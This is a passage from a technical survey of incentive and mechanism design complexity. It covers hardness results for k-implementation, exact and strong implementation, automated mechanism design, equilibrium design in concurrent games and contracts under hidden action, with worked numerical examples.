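| 2A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

At first, strategy 2 dominates both 2A and 2C. The designer can make 2A dominate strategy 2 instead by promising player 1 enough in the last three columns. With no budget, it can make these promises only if player 2 will never play 2C, 3C or 4C. Choosing A to cover element 2 therefore rules out C for every element, and choosing C would likewise rule out A.

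This is not enough to encode the puzzle, because the players might settle on one element and ignore the rest. Player 2's payoffs prevent this by giving player 2 a payoff of 1 for naming the element after the one in player 1's desired strategy, whether alone or together with a set. Element 1 comes after element 6.

Suppose the designer has found promises that cost nothing, and that 2A is one of player 2's undominated strategies. The argument then goes round all the elements:

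1. Against 2A, player 1's undesired strategy 2 gives 2. The only desired strategy that gives as much without a payment is 2A, so 2A must dominate 2 and remain undominated for player 1.
2. When player 1 plays 2A, player 2's undesired strategy 3 gives 1. Only 3A and 3C give as much without a payment, so one of them must remain undominated for player 2. It must be 3A, because the previous step ruled out C.
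3. The same reasoning applies to element 3, then to element 4, and so on until every element has a set that covers it.

No two of these sets can overlap, so they form an exact cover. Conversely, given an exact cover, the designer can promise large rewards for playing the cover's strategies against strategies outside it. In the example, only 1A, 2A, 3A, 4B, 5B and 6B remain for either player, and the designer pays nothing.

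If there is no exact cover, the designer must be prepared to pay at least 1, because all the payoffs are whole numbers. An algorithm that always came within a fixed multiple of the lowest cost would find a free solution whenever one exists, and would therefore solve the exact cover problem. No efficient algorithm can guarantee any such multiple unless P = NP. For comparison, the corresponding limit for forbidding one agent's actions at minimum cost grows with the number of state-action pairs.

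Chen and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies mainly in choosing, for each undesired strategy, a desired one to dominate it. Once these choices and the remaining strategies are known, the cheapest promises are easy to calculate. In each remaining situation, the designer adds just enough to a desired strategy's payoff to match the best of the strategies it has to dominate. The choices are hard because they depend on one another. For example, whether 2A can dominate 2 for free depends on which strategies player 2 might still play, which depends on the designer's choices for the other elements.

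### When every desired strategy must survive

Monderer and Tennenholtz hoped to avoid the difficulty by fixing in advance which strategies remain undominated. In an exact implementation, these are all the desired strategies and no others. They gave an efficient algorithm that raises each player's payment by the same amount in every desired outcome until all the undesired strategies are dominated.

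Eidenbenz and colleagues found a game where this algorithm pays 5 although 3 is enough. Paying each player the same amount in every outcome can be wasteful when players need the payments in different outcomes. For instance, if player 1 needs 3 in one outcome and player 2 needs 2 in another, the designer never has to pay more than 3, but equal payments would cost 5 in every outcome.

Chen and colleagues proved that exact implementation is also NP-hard for two players. They reduced from the problem of colouring the vertices of a graph with three colours so that neighbours always differ. Each vertex v is an undesired strategy, and each combination of a vertex and a colour, such as "v red", is a desired one. "v red" gives a player the same payoff as v, except that it gives 1 less if the other player names v with a different colour or names a neighbour of v with red.

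To make "v red" dominate v, the designer must pay the player 1 in those cases. The budget is also 1, so the designer can pay only one player in any outcome. If it chose red for two neighbours u and v, it would owe both players when one plays "u red" and the other plays "v red". It would also owe both if it chose a different colour for the same vertex for each player. The designer can therefore stay within the budget only if the graph has a valid colouring. The set of surviving strategies is fixed, so the hardness comes entirely from choosing which desired strategy dominates each undesired one.

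### Sets that cost nothing

Exact implementation is easier when the budget is zero. Chen and colleagues define a promise-Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies for each player such that, for every strategy outside a player's set, some strategy in the set does at least as well whatever the other players choose from their sets. When each set contains one strategy, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. In the game with a, b and x, the acceptable outcomes would form a promise-Nash equilibrium if x gave 10 against c instead of 11, even though none of them is a Nash equilibrium.

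A designer can implement any promise-Nash equilibrium for free by promising players large rewards for staying in the set when another player leaves it. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could describe self-enforcing morality, where nobody has a reason to act immorally as long as everyone else acts morally.

They state that no other sets can be implemented for free, but this is true only if every strategy in the set has to survive. In the service-provider example, suppose the designer accepts any outcome in which agent 1 uses the fast provider. These outcomes are not a promise-Nash equilibrium, because agent 1 prefers the slow provider when agent 2 uses the fast one. The designer can still implement the set for free by ensuring that agent 2 uses the slow provider.

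The difference between checking a set of strategies and finding one explains two results that seem to conflict. Eidenbenz, Oswald and colleagues (2007), in *Mechanism Design by Creditability*, report that a designer can efficiently decide whether it can implement strategy profiles at no cost, while Chen and colleagues prove that the zero-budget problem is NP-hard. Checking whether a given set is a promise-Nash equilibrium is easy, since the designer only has to compare each strategy outside the set with each one in it. The hard part is finding such a set among the exponentially many subsets of the acceptable strategies.

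### Games with few players or strategies

The hardness proofs for two players require many strategies, but games with few strategies per player can also be hard if there are many players. Chen and colleagues describe such games compactly as graphical games, in which each player's payoff depends only on its own strategy and those of its neighbours in a graph. With 30 players and two strategies each, an ordinary payoff table has about a billion entries per player. If each player has only three neighbours, 16 entries per player are enough.

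The problem is NP-hard even for graphical games of this kind with three neighbours and two strategies per player. The reduction represents each set in an exact-cover puzzle as a player that chooses to be in or out of the cover. Each element is also a player, and its neighbours are the three sets that contain it. An element's undesired strategy gives it a payoff 1 higher than its desired one unless exactly one of those sets is in the cover. The designer can influence the set players with promises it never has to pay, but it can avoid paying the element players only by finding an exact cover. Chen and colleagues leave open the cases where each player depends on only two others or where the graph is a tree.

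When there are few players and strategies, the designer can try every way of assigning a desired strategy to dominate each undesired one. Eidenbenz and colleagues proposed an algorithm of this kind for exact implementation, but Chen and colleagues found that it fails to check whether one desired strategy dominates another. In their counterexample, two players each have strategies s1 and s2, and s1 is always better by 1. Both strategies are desired for player 1, but only s1 is desired for player 2. The algorithm finds nothing to eliminate and adds no payments, so s2 remains dominated for player 1 although it is desired. The designer could fix this at no cost by promising player 1 a payment of 2 when both play s2, because player 2 never plays s2.

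Chen and colleagues' repair uses the same idea. It pairs each of a player's desired strategies with a different undesired combination of the other players' strategies, and makes the desired strategy the best choice against that combination, so that no other strategy can dominate it. This works if no player has more desired strategies than there are such combinations. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the counterexample has a free solution without meeting it.

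The repaired algorithm is fast only for small games. With two players who each have three desired and four undesired strategies, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 assignments to compare, and with ten of each there are 10²⁰.

Deng and colleagues limit the largest payment to any one player instead of the total. With n players, the solution costs at most n times the lowest possible total. The problem is still NP-hard, but they write it as a mixed integer program. For two players with random payoffs, a standard solver took 0.09 seconds on average with 10 strategies per player and 216 seconds with 70. An exhaustive search for the lowest total took 580 seconds with nine strategies per player. Across 500 random games with 10 strategies per player, a version of the program that minimised the sum of separate limits for the two players gave totals that were on average less than 1% higher than those from the exhaustive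 search. These games were random, so the results are weak evidence about games built to be difficult.

Deng and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm for their problem in supermodular games, where each player's strategies have an order and a player gains more from moving up when the others move up. If the desired strategies form an unbroken range, the designer only needs to consider unbroken ranges of surviving strategies. For two players with 10 desired strategies each, this leaves 3,025 possibilities instead of about a million.

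All these results assume that the designer knows the players' payoffs. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that private information can make even an equilibrium impossible to implement at any price. In their example, a player learns privately which of two games it is in. The designer sees only whether the player chooses "up" or "down", so it has to offer the same payments in both games. For one possible action of the other player, "up" gives 0 and "down" gives 7 in the first game, where the designer wants "up". In the second game, "up" gives 5 and "down" gives 4, but the designer wants "down". The payment for "up" would therefore have to exceed the payment for "down" by at least 7 to work in the first game, and fall short of it by at least 1 to work in the second.

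## Rules for agents with private information

A designer who does not know the agents' preferences can ask about them, but the agents may lie if lying gets them a better result. Mechanism design is the study of rules that work despite this. Each agent has private information, called its type, such as how much an item is worth to it. The agents send messages, and the designer's rules, called a mechanism, turn these messages into an outcome and sometimes payments. The designer knows which types are possible and how likely each one is, but only the agent knows its actual type.

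Finding a good mechanism can be easy or NP-hard, depending on whether the designer may use payments or choose outcomes at random. These results assume the agents will play the equilibrium the designer wants. If every equilibrium has to be good, the designer may need a different kind of mechanism.

### Why honest reports are enough

The simplest mechanism asks each agent to report its type. It is incentive compatible if no agent can gain by lying. This condition has two common versions. The stronger one requires honesty to be a dominant strategy, meaning it is optimal whatever the other agents report. The weaker one requires honesty to be a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, meaning it is optimal on average as long as the others are also honest.

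A result called the revelation principle lets the designer restrict the search to such mechanisms. *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) explains it by imagining an interface between the agents and some other mechanism. Each agent reports a type to the interface, which then sends the message that an agent of that type would have chosen to send. Since the interface already acts in each agent's interest, no agent has a reason to lie to it.

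For example, suppose two bidders each value a painting at some amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. The higher bidder wins and pays their bid. In equilibrium, each bids half their value. The auctioneer could instead ask the bidders for their values and bid half of each value on their behalf. A bidder who values the painting at 60 wants to bid 30, and reporting 60 achieves this. The winner and the price are the same as before.

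The principle preserves outcomes, but *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2016) points out that an equivalent mechanism with dominant strategies may need exponentially more communication than the original. With 30 items for sale, for instance, an agent might have to report its value for each of about a billion combinations.

### Computing the best mechanism

Economists usually look for mechanisms that work in a wide range of situations. Conitzer and Sandholm proposed that a computer should instead design a new mechanism for each situation, an approach called automated mechanism design. This can avoid some impossibility results, because a mechanism designed for a particular list of types does not have to work for any others. One such result, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, implies that if there are at least three possible outcomes and no single agent dictates the choice,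 some agent will have a reason to lie under some preferences.

The input consists of the possible outcomes, the agents' possible types and their probabilities, and a table of how much each type values each outcome. The designer also has an objective, such as the total value to all agents. Conitzer and Sandholm's smallest example has three outcomes and two agents. Agent 1 is equally likely to be either of two types, here called "mild" and "keen", and agent 2 has only one type.

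| Outcome | Value to agent 1 if mild | Value to agent 1 if keen | Value to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If the designer knew agent 1's type, it would choose outcome 3 for the mild type and outcome 1 for the keen type. The total value would be 4 for the mild type and 8 for the keen type, an average of 6. But if the designer had to ask, a mild agent would claim to be keen, because it gets 1 from outcome 1 and nothing from outcome 3. The best deterministic mechanism chooses outcome 2 for the mild type and outcome 1 for the keen type, for an average of (2 + 8)/2 = 5.

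The designer can do better by tossing a coin. If agent 1 reports that it is mild, the mechanism chooses outcome 2 or outcome 3 with equal probability. A mild agent then expects a value of 1 whether it reports honestly or lies. The expected total value is 3 when agent 1 is mild and 8 when it is keen, an average of 5.5.

This value depends on optimistic tie-breaking, because a mild agent loses nothing by lying, and the average would fall to 4.5 if it did. The designer can prevent this by choosing outcome 2 with probability 0.55. The mild agent then gains 0.1 by being honest, and the average falls only to 5.45.

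### Why deterministic mechanisms are hard to find

With 10 types for each of two agents and five outcomes, there are 5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹, deterministic mechanisms. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that deciding whether a deterministic mechanism can reach a given expected value is NP-complete, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP. This holds for two agents without payments, even when the objective is the total value, and it holds for both versions of incentive compatibility, though for different reasons.

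For dominant strategies, the hardness proof reduces from the independent-set problem, which asks for a large set of vertices in a graph with no edges between them. Each agent has one type for each vertex. If both agents report the same vertex, the mechanism can choose a "high" outcome, worth 2 to each agent regardless of type, or a "low" outcome, worth 1 to each if the reports are true. If they report two vertices joined by an edge, the designer can reach its goal only by giving one agent a very large payoff and the other 1.

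The agent with the payoff of 1 could copy the other agent's report. If the mechanism chose the high outcome for that vertex, copying would give a payoff of 2, so the agent would lie. The mechanism therefore cannot choose the high outcome at both ends of an edge. This means the vertices with high outcomes form an independent set, and the total value rises with its size.

For Bayes-Nash equilibrium, the reduction is from the knapsack problem. The weight limit comes from the need to keep agent 2 honest rather than from a budget. Each item is a type of agent 1, and packing it means giving that type its favourite outcome, which reduces agent 2's expected utility from honesty by the item's weight. If the total weight exceeds the limit, agent 2 does better by pretending to be a different type.

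*Open problem* (Conitzer, 2026) adds that without payments, the deterministic problem is NP-hard even if only one agent has private information, so the difficulty does not require strategic interaction between agents.

### Why randomising makes the problem easy

Conitzer and Sandholm show that a linear program finds the best mechanism if the designer may choose outcomes at random. The unknowns are the probabilities of choosing each outcome after each combination of reports. An agent's expected value is linear in these probabilities, so the requirement that honesty be at least as good as a particular lie is a linear inequality. The objective is also linear. For two agents with 10 types each and five outcomes, there are 500 unknowns. Dominant strategies require 2,000 inequalities about honesty, and Bayes-Nash equilibrium requires 200.

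A deterministic mechanism must satisfy the same inequalities, but with every probability equal to 0 or 1. This restriction makes the problem hard. If two mechanisms are incentive compatible, choosing between them by coin toss is too, since honesty is optimal under both. The randomised mechanisms therefore form a convex set, with no gaps to obstruct a search, while the deterministic ones are isolated points. Part of a bonus achieved nothing in Ben-Porat and colleagues' knapsack problem, but here a four-fifths chance of an outcome is worth four-fifths as much to the agent as the outcome itself.

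The linear program is efficient only for a fixed number of agents. With 20 agents who each have two types, there are over a million combinations of reports, and the mechanism must specify what to do for each one. Randomising may also be unacceptable in many real applications, as Conitzer points out.

Payments can also make the problem easy. In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, the designer chooses the outcome with the highest total value and charges each agent for the loss it causes the others. In the example with three outcomes, choosing outcome 1 instead of outcome 3 lowers agent 2's value by 4, so agent 1 pays 4 for outcome 1. Agent 1 still prefers outcome 1 if it is keen, since 8 − 4 = 4 is more than 0, but not if it is mild. The designer gets the full average of 6 without randomising.

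This works in general if agents care about money in the same way as about outcomes and the designer does not mind where the money goes. The designer may instead want the payments to add up to zero, so that no money leaves the group. In the example, agent 1 could pay agent 2, whose preferences are already known. But if both agents have private information, a payment that keeps one honest may give the other a reason to lie. Conitzer raises the open question of whether an efficient algorithm can find the best deterministic mechanism with balanced payments for a fixed number of agents, when honesty must be a dominant strategy and no agent may end up worse off for taking part.

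The difficulty also depends on how the designer describes the mechanism. *On the Computational Properties of Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2021) shows that checking whether honesty is always optimal is easy if a table lists the outcome for every combination of reports, but co-NP-complete if a logic circuit calculates the outcomes. With a circuit, a single profitable lie quickly proves that the mechanism fails, but there is no efficient general way to establish that no such lie exists unless P = NP. The results differ because difficulty is measured relative to the length of the description, and a circuit can be exponentially shorter than the table it replaces.

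### When the desired rule is fixed

So far, the designer has been looking for the best rule. Now suppose it already knows which outcome it wants for each combination of types. Economists call this assignment of outcomes to types a social choice function. A mechanism weakly implements the function if some equilibrium produces the desired outcomes, and strongly implements it if at least one equilibrium exists and every equilibrium produces them.

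With payments, weak implementation is easy to check, as is finding the cheapest rewards for a single target policy. For each pair of types, the designer calculates how much more an agent of the first type values its own outcome than the outcome meant for the second type. In the example with three outcomes, this difference is 0 − 1 = −1 for the mild type and 8 − 0 = 8 for the keen type. Suitable payments exist exactly when these differences add up to at least zero around every cycle of types. Here they add up to 7, so suitable payments exist. The payments don't affect the sum, because going around the cycle adds each one once and subtracts it once.

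The same test explains why no payment can implement the equilibrium in Monderer and Tennenholtz's example. The player's preference opposes the designer's by 7 in one game and by 1 in the other. The sum is −8, so asking the player which game it is in would not help the designer.

### Why the revelation principle fails for strong implementation

An honest equilibrium may exist alongside others in which everyone lies. For example, suppose two inspectors both know whether a bridge is safe. A designer who wants to open the bridge if it is safe and close it otherwise asks each inspector for a report. The designer opens the bridge only if both say "safe", and pays each inspector 3 if the reports match. Each inspector loses 2 if an unsafe bridge opens but does not otherwise care about the decision.

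Honesty is an equilibrium, because an inspector who contradicts an honest colleague loses the payment. But always saying "safe" is also an equilibrium. If the bridge is unsafe and the other inspector says "safe", an inspector gets 3 − 2 = 1 by agreeing and 0 by disagreeing. An employer faces a similar problem if its bonus scheme has one equilibrium where everyone works hard and another where everyone shirks.

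The designer can eliminate the bad equilibrium by giving inspector 1 an extra message that means "the other report is false". If inspector 1 sends it, the designer does the opposite of what inspector 2's report suggests, and gives inspector 1 a reward of 2 for closing the bridge or 4 for opening it.

| Bridge | Inspector 2 says | Inspector 1's payoff from agreeing | Inspector 1's payoff from the extra message |
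|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | "safe" (true) | 3 | 2 |
| Unsafe | "unsafe" (true) | 3 | 2 |
| Unsafe | "safe" (false) | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | "unsafe" (false) | 3 | 4 |

Inspector 1 gains from the extra message only when inspector 2 is lying. Honesty is therefore still an equilibrium, but the two inspectors can no longer settle on the same lie.

This shows why the revelation principle does not extend to strong implementation. A mechanism may contain messages that nobody sends in equilibrium but that prevent bad equilibria. If agents can report only their types, these messages are unavailable and the bad equilibria may return.

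Thielen and Krumke (2009), in *Complexity of Strong Implementability*, call such an extra message a flag. They say that a flag selectively eliminates a bad equilibrium if some type of the agent expects to gain by raising it in that equilibrium, but no type expects to gain by raising it in the honest equilibrium.

Flags can create new equilibria, so the designer gives another agent a counterflag. Suppose inspector 2 normally receives nothing when inspector 1 raises the flag. If inspector 2 answers with the counterflag, the designer acts as if both had said "safe" but charges inspector 1 a fee of 1. If inspector 1 has not raised the flag, the counterflag counts as a report of "safe" and inspector 2 pays the fee.

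Inspector 2 would now always answer a flag with the counterflag, so inspector 1 would do better to say "safe" and avoid the fee. No equilibrium can therefore include the flag, and without a flag inspector 2 has no reason to use the counterflag. Like the promises to players who avoid dominated strategies, these messages cost the designer nothing because nobody uses them.

Mookherjee and Reichelstein showed in 1990 that this method can remove all the bad equilibria, one after another. Thielen and Krumke combine this result with its converse: with payments, a social choice function is strongly implementable if and only if there is an incentive-compatible mechanism in which agents report only their types and flags can selectively eliminate every bad equilibrium.

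Payments alone may not be enough to satisfy this condition. If the inspectors cared only about money, no mechanism could strongly implement the designer's rule. Their payoffs would not depend on whether the bridge was safe, so any pair of messages that was an equilibrium for a safe bridge would also be an equilibrium for an unsafe one.

The theorem's guarantee about "every equilibrium" is also limited to equilibria in which agents do not randomise. In the bridge example, a randomised equilibrium remains when the bridge is unsafe. Inspector 1 says "safe" or raises the flag with equal probability, and inspector 2 says "safe" or uses the counterflag with equal probability. Neither can gain by changing its behaviour, and the unsafe bridge opens three-quarters of the time.

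### How hard it is to rule out every bad equilibrium

Thielen and Krumke use their condition to show that the problem is in PSPACE. If two agents have 10 types each, each agent has 10¹⁰ possible ways of matching reports to types, which gives 10²⁰ combinations of strategies. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It guesses the payments for each combination of reports.
2. It goes through the combinations of strategies one at a time and checks whether each is an equilibrium.
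3. Whenever it finds a bad equilibrium, it guesses a flag and checks that the flag meets both conditions.

The algorithm only needs to store the payments and the combination it is checking. Because a real computer cannot guess correctly, it tries every possibility, reusing the same memory. Most of the proof shows that the payments never need too many digits to fit in memory.

This result is only an upper bound. Thielen and Krumke think the problem is unlikely to be in NP and conjecture that it is PSPACE-hard, which would make it PSPACE-complete, but they do not prove that it is hard. No proof of the conjecture seems to have appeared since.

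Their own theorem makes the conjecture doubtful. The problem is to decide whether there are payments such that, for every bad equilibrium, some flag eliminates it. The payments, strategies and flags all have short descriptions, and a computer can quickly check whether a given flag works. Problems of this form are no higher than the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above the designer's problem in an MDP. If such a problem were PSPACE-complete, every problem in PSPACE would also be at the third level or below, which most researchers do not believe.

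A designer who can determine that a suitable mechanism exists may still be unable to use it. The standard construction adds messages to rule out one bad equilibrium at a time, so the mechanism may have exponentially many messages.

With a single agent, the problem is easy. Flags cannot help, because there is no other agent's report to base them on. In a bad equilibrium, the agent already gets at least as much as it would from honesty, so if it preferred raising a flag to lying, it would also prefer raising the flag to telling the truth. The designer must therefore choose payments that make honesty strictly better for the agent than any lie that changes the outcome. These conditions are linear inequalities, so a linear program can decide whether they have a solution. In the example with three outcomes, any charge between 1 and 8 for outcome 1 satisfies them.

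### Dominant strategies

Strong implementation is simpler when the designer considers only dominant strategies. In *Strong Implementation of Social Choice Functions in Dominant Strategies*, Krumke and Thielen prove that this version of the problem is in NP. A strategy is dominant if each of its reports is optimal for the corresponding type whatever the others do, so the designer can examine individual pairs of types and reports instead of whole strategies. With 100 combinations of types, there are at most 100² = 10,000 bad pairs to eliminate. The mechanism therefore needs only a polynomial number of extra messages. Krumke and Thielen suspect that the problem is NP-complete but do not prove it.

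The designer can avoid this difficulty by using only mechanisms in which agents report their types and honesty is a dominant strategy. Thielen and Westphal give an efficient algorithm for this case in *A Combinatorial Algorithm for Strong Implementation of Social Choice Functions*. It begins with the test for cycles and finds payments that make honesty at least as good as lying. It then lowers some payments slightly so that honesty is strictly better in as many comparisons as possible. A comparison cannot become strict if it belongs to a cycle whose numbers add up to zero, because any change in payments that made honesty strictly better in that comparison would make lying better in another comparison in the cycle.

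Thielen and Westphal say that these simple mechanisms are enough for most strongly implementable functions, but *Full implementation of social choice functions in dominant strategies* gives an example of one that no mechanism can strongly implement if agents report only their types. The paper also puts the running time of the efficient algorithm at n · |Θ| · |X|³, up to a constant factor, where n is the number of agents, |Θ| the number of combinations of types and |X| the number of outcomes. For a decision about whether to build a bridge, |X| is 2, so the time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the input.

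The weakness of this approach is that it considers only equilibria in dominant strategies. In the bridge example, saying "safe" regardless of the truth was optimal only if the other inspector did the same. It was therefore not a dominant strategy, and the approach would not count it as a bad equilibrium.

### Goals stated as logical formulas

Even without private information, requiring every equilibrium to be good can make incentive design harder. Researchers have studied this in games where the designer's goal is a logical formula, which can describe a very large set of acceptable outcomes in a few symbols.

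In *Incentive engineering for Boolean games*, Wooldridge, Endriss and colleagues (2013) consider players who each control some true-or-false variables. Each player's goal is a formula that may also depend on other players' variables. Players want above all to achieve their goals, and only then to keep their costs low. The designer knows these goals and costs, and can tax players for setting any variable to a particular value.

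In one of their examples, player 2 controls the variables q and r and wants at least one of them to be true. Player 1 wants q to be true but has no control over it. Making q true has a cost of 10 for player 2, while making r true is free, so player 2 chooses r. Suppose the designer wants q to be true. With a tax of 10 on making r true, player 2 is indifferent between the two, so one equilibrium is good and another is bad. With a tax of 11, player 2 chooses q, so every equilibrium is good.

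The designer cannot use taxes to make a player give up its goal. Player 2, for example, will never make both variables false, however high the taxes are. In the basic reward design problem, by contrast, a large enough reward could always outweigh the agent's other reasons.

*Endogenous games with goals* (2013) studies a version in which the players make payments to one another. The problem is to decide whether some set of payments leaves at least one equilibrium and makes every equilibrium satisfy a given formula, and it is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. *Equilibrium Refinement through Negotiation in Binary Voting* (2014) shows that it is at least as hard to decide whether payments between voters can ensure that every equilibrium satisfies all the voters' goals.

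*Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2019) extends this approach to games that go on forever. All players move at the same time, and each tries to maximise its long-run average payoff. The designer has a fixed budget for subsidies, which it can assign to any player in any state. If the budget were unlimited, the weak version would be trivial whenever the players could satisfy the designer's formula.

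The later journal version, *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2023), illustrates the problem with two delivery robots on a grid of three squares by two. Each robot travels back and forth between two opposite corners. Every move subtracts 1 from its payoff, and reaching the next corner adds 3. The fastest route takes two moves through either middle square, for an average payoff of 0.5 per move. If the robots use different middle squares, they never meet. If they use the same one, they repeatedly risk a collision. Their payoffs are the same in both cases, so both are equilibria.

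The designer needs no subsidies to solve the weak version of the problem here, since a good equilibrium already exists. To rule out the bad equilibria, the designer could pay each robot a small amount for using a different middle square.

The complexity of the general problem depends on the language the designer's formula is written in. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can describe patterns over time, such as "every request eventually receives an answer". GR(1) is a simpler part of LTL, with formulas of the form "if certain things keep happening forever, then certain other things do too".

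For GR(1) formulas, Gutierrez and colleagues prove that the weak version is NP-complete and the strong version is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. In an equilibrium, the other players can deter a player from deviating by threatening to keep its payoff as low as possible afterwards. The weak version can therefore be solved by guessing the subsidies and these threats, then using a linear program to check whether the game has a suitable path. The strong version also requires every equilibrium to satisfy the formula, and this extra condition raises the problem to the second level.

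For LTL formulas, both versions are PSPACE-complete. The stronger requirement does not change the complexity class because LTL is already so hard to check. Even if all payoffs are zero and the designer has no money, the weak version includes the PSPACE-complete problem of deciding whether a system has a path that satisfies an LTL formula, so the hardness does not come from the incentives. The hardness of the weak version for GR(1) does not come from them either, because with no budget and a formula that is always true, the problem is to decide whether the game has an equilibrium, which is already NP-hard. Only the strong version for GR(1) clearly shows the effect of having to make every equilibrium good.

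The journal version also considers a designer who requires the players' welfare, measured as either their total payoff or the lowest individual payoff, to reach some threshold. All four results stay the same.

The problem can become much harder if the players' own goals are LTL formulas. Gutierrez and colleagues note that even deciding whether some equilibrium satisfies a given formula is then 2EXPTIME-complete. 2EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially. *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (2023) shows that deciding whether taxes can make every equilibrium satisfy a formula, while leaving at least one equilibrium, is 2EXPTIME-hard. The proof again uses a formula that is always true, so the only question is whether an equilibrium exists. The paper also suggests that some formulas may require taxes that depend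 on the entire history of the game, which no mechanism with finite memory could impose.

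## Contracts when actions cannot be observed

The designers discussed so far could usually see what an agent did or what message it sent, but an employer often sees only results. A salesperson may have a good month through hard work or luck, and a student who passes an exam may understand the subject or have memorised old papers. Contract theory studies how to pay people when the agent chooses its action in private and the designer can pay only for outcomes.

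When the possible actions and outcomes fit in a short table, a computer can quickly find the best contract. The problem becomes hard when there are too many outcomes or combinations of actions to list, when the designer does not know what kind of agent it is dealing with, or when it must choose a team.

### The cheapest contract for a chosen action

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes the standard model. Action i costs the agent c_i and leads to outcome j with probability q_ij. A contract sets a payment t_j for each outcome j. Payments cannot be negative, so the designer cannot fine the agent for a bad result. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected payment minus cost, and breaks ties in the designer's favour.

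The cheapest contract that makes action i optimal is the solution to a linear program:

minimise Σ_j q_ij · t_j

subject to Σ_j q_ij · t_j − c_i ≥ Σ_j q_kj · t_j − c_k for every other action k, and t_j ≥ 0 for every outcome j.

The designer solves one such program for each action, subtracts the expected payment from the expected value of that action's outcomes, and chooses the action with the largest difference. With 10 actions and 20 outcomes, the designer solves 10 programs with 20 unknowns each.

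For example, suppose that effort costs the agent 1 and succeeds with probability 0.8, while idleness costs nothing and succeeds with probability 0.2. The designer should pay nothing for failure, since paying for it would only make idleness more attractive. A payment of t for success makes effort optimal if 0.8t − 1 ≥ 0.2t, so t must be at least 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The designer then expects to pay 0.8 × 1.67 ≈ 1.33. If the designer could observe effort, it could pay 1.

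This method also works for a designer who only wants to forbid some actions. The designer solves a program for each permitted action, adding a margin to the inequalities for the forbidden ones. Forbidding actions at minimum cost was NP-hard in Banihashem and colleagues' setting because the agent acted in many states that shared rewards, whereas here the agent makes a single choice from a short list.

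### Effort that the agent can fake

Now suppose the agent can also fake its work, at a cost of 0.3, and that faked work succeeds with probability 0.7. The agent's expected gain from each action depends on the payment for success:

| Payment for success | Idleness | Faking | Real effort | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.60 | Idleness |
| 1.67 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.33 | Faking |
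| 5.00 | 1.00 | 3.20 | 3.00 | Faking |
| 7.00 | 1.40 | 4.60 | 4.60 | Faking or effort |
| 8.00 | 1.60 | 5.30 | 5.40 | Real effort |

Effort is optimal only if 0.8t − 1 ≥ 0.7t − 0.3, which requires a payment of at least 7. Any payment between 0.6 and 7 makes the agent fake its work. The required payment is so high because effort succeeds only slightly more often than faking. Each extra unit of payment raises the agent's expected payoff from effort by just 0.1 more than its payoff from faking, and without payment, effort leaves the agent 0.7 worse off than faking.

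For the same reason, guarding against small errors by the agent is expensive. If the agent might choose any action within 0.1 of the best, the designer must offer a payment of more than 8 instead of 7. Without the option of faking, the payment would rise only from 1.67 to 1.83.

If faking succeeds as often as effort, no payment can make the agent choose effort, because it expects the same payment either way and saves 0.7 by faking. Dütting and colleagues give the general condition, which Hermalin and Katz proved in 1991. Some contract makes an action optimal unless a random mixture of the other actions produces the same outcomes with the same probabilities at a lower average cost. For instance, if faking succeeds with probability 0.9, an agent that fakes six times out of seven and is otherwise idle succeeds with probability 0.8, at an average cost of only 0.26. No contract can then make effort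 optimal, even one that pays for failure as well as success.

Better measurement can solve this problem when a larger payment cannot. Suppose faking succeeds with probability 0.8, but an inspection exposes half of all faked successes. If the designer pays only for successes that pass inspection, faking earns the payment with probability 0.4. Effort is then optimal when 0.8t − 1 ≥ 0.4t − 0.3, so a payment of 1.75 is enough.

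The designer may not know that faking is possible. Dütting and colleagues describe a result by Carroll that when the designer knows only some of the agent's actions, a linear contract maximises the designer's worst-case profit. A linear contract gives the agent a fixed share of the value it produces. Suppose a success is worth 10, the agent's share is 35%, and the designer knows about real effort, which produces 8 on average and costs the agent 1. Effort gives the agent 0.35 × 8 − 1 = 1.8, so the agent will choose an unknown action only if its share of the resulting value averages at least 1.8. The designer's 65% then averages at least 3.34.

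However, this guarantee assumes that the designer can measure what it values. If a faked success looks like a real one but is worth nothing, the designer still pays the agent 3.5 for it, and the guarantee fails.

### Too many outcomes

Suppose a company hires an agent to sell 30 products, and the outcome is the set of products sold. The linear program then has about a billion unknowns, one for each possible outcome. If each product sells independently of the others, the description of the problem is still short, because it needs only each product's value and its probability of selling under each action. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2020) study this model in *The Complexity of Contracts*.

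Finding the best contract is NP-hard even when the number of actions is fixed. The designer wants to pay for outcomes that are much more likely under the intended action than under the alternatives, because these are strong evidence that the agent took the intended action. Even with only three actions, it is NP-hard to find the set of sales that best distinguishes the intended action from a weighted mixture of the other two.

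If the number of actions is not fixed, it is NP-hard to find a contract whose profit is within any constant factor of the best. The proof uses the fact that it is NP-hard to distinguish a fully satisfiable logical formula from one in which at most slightly more than seven-eighths of the clauses can be true at once.

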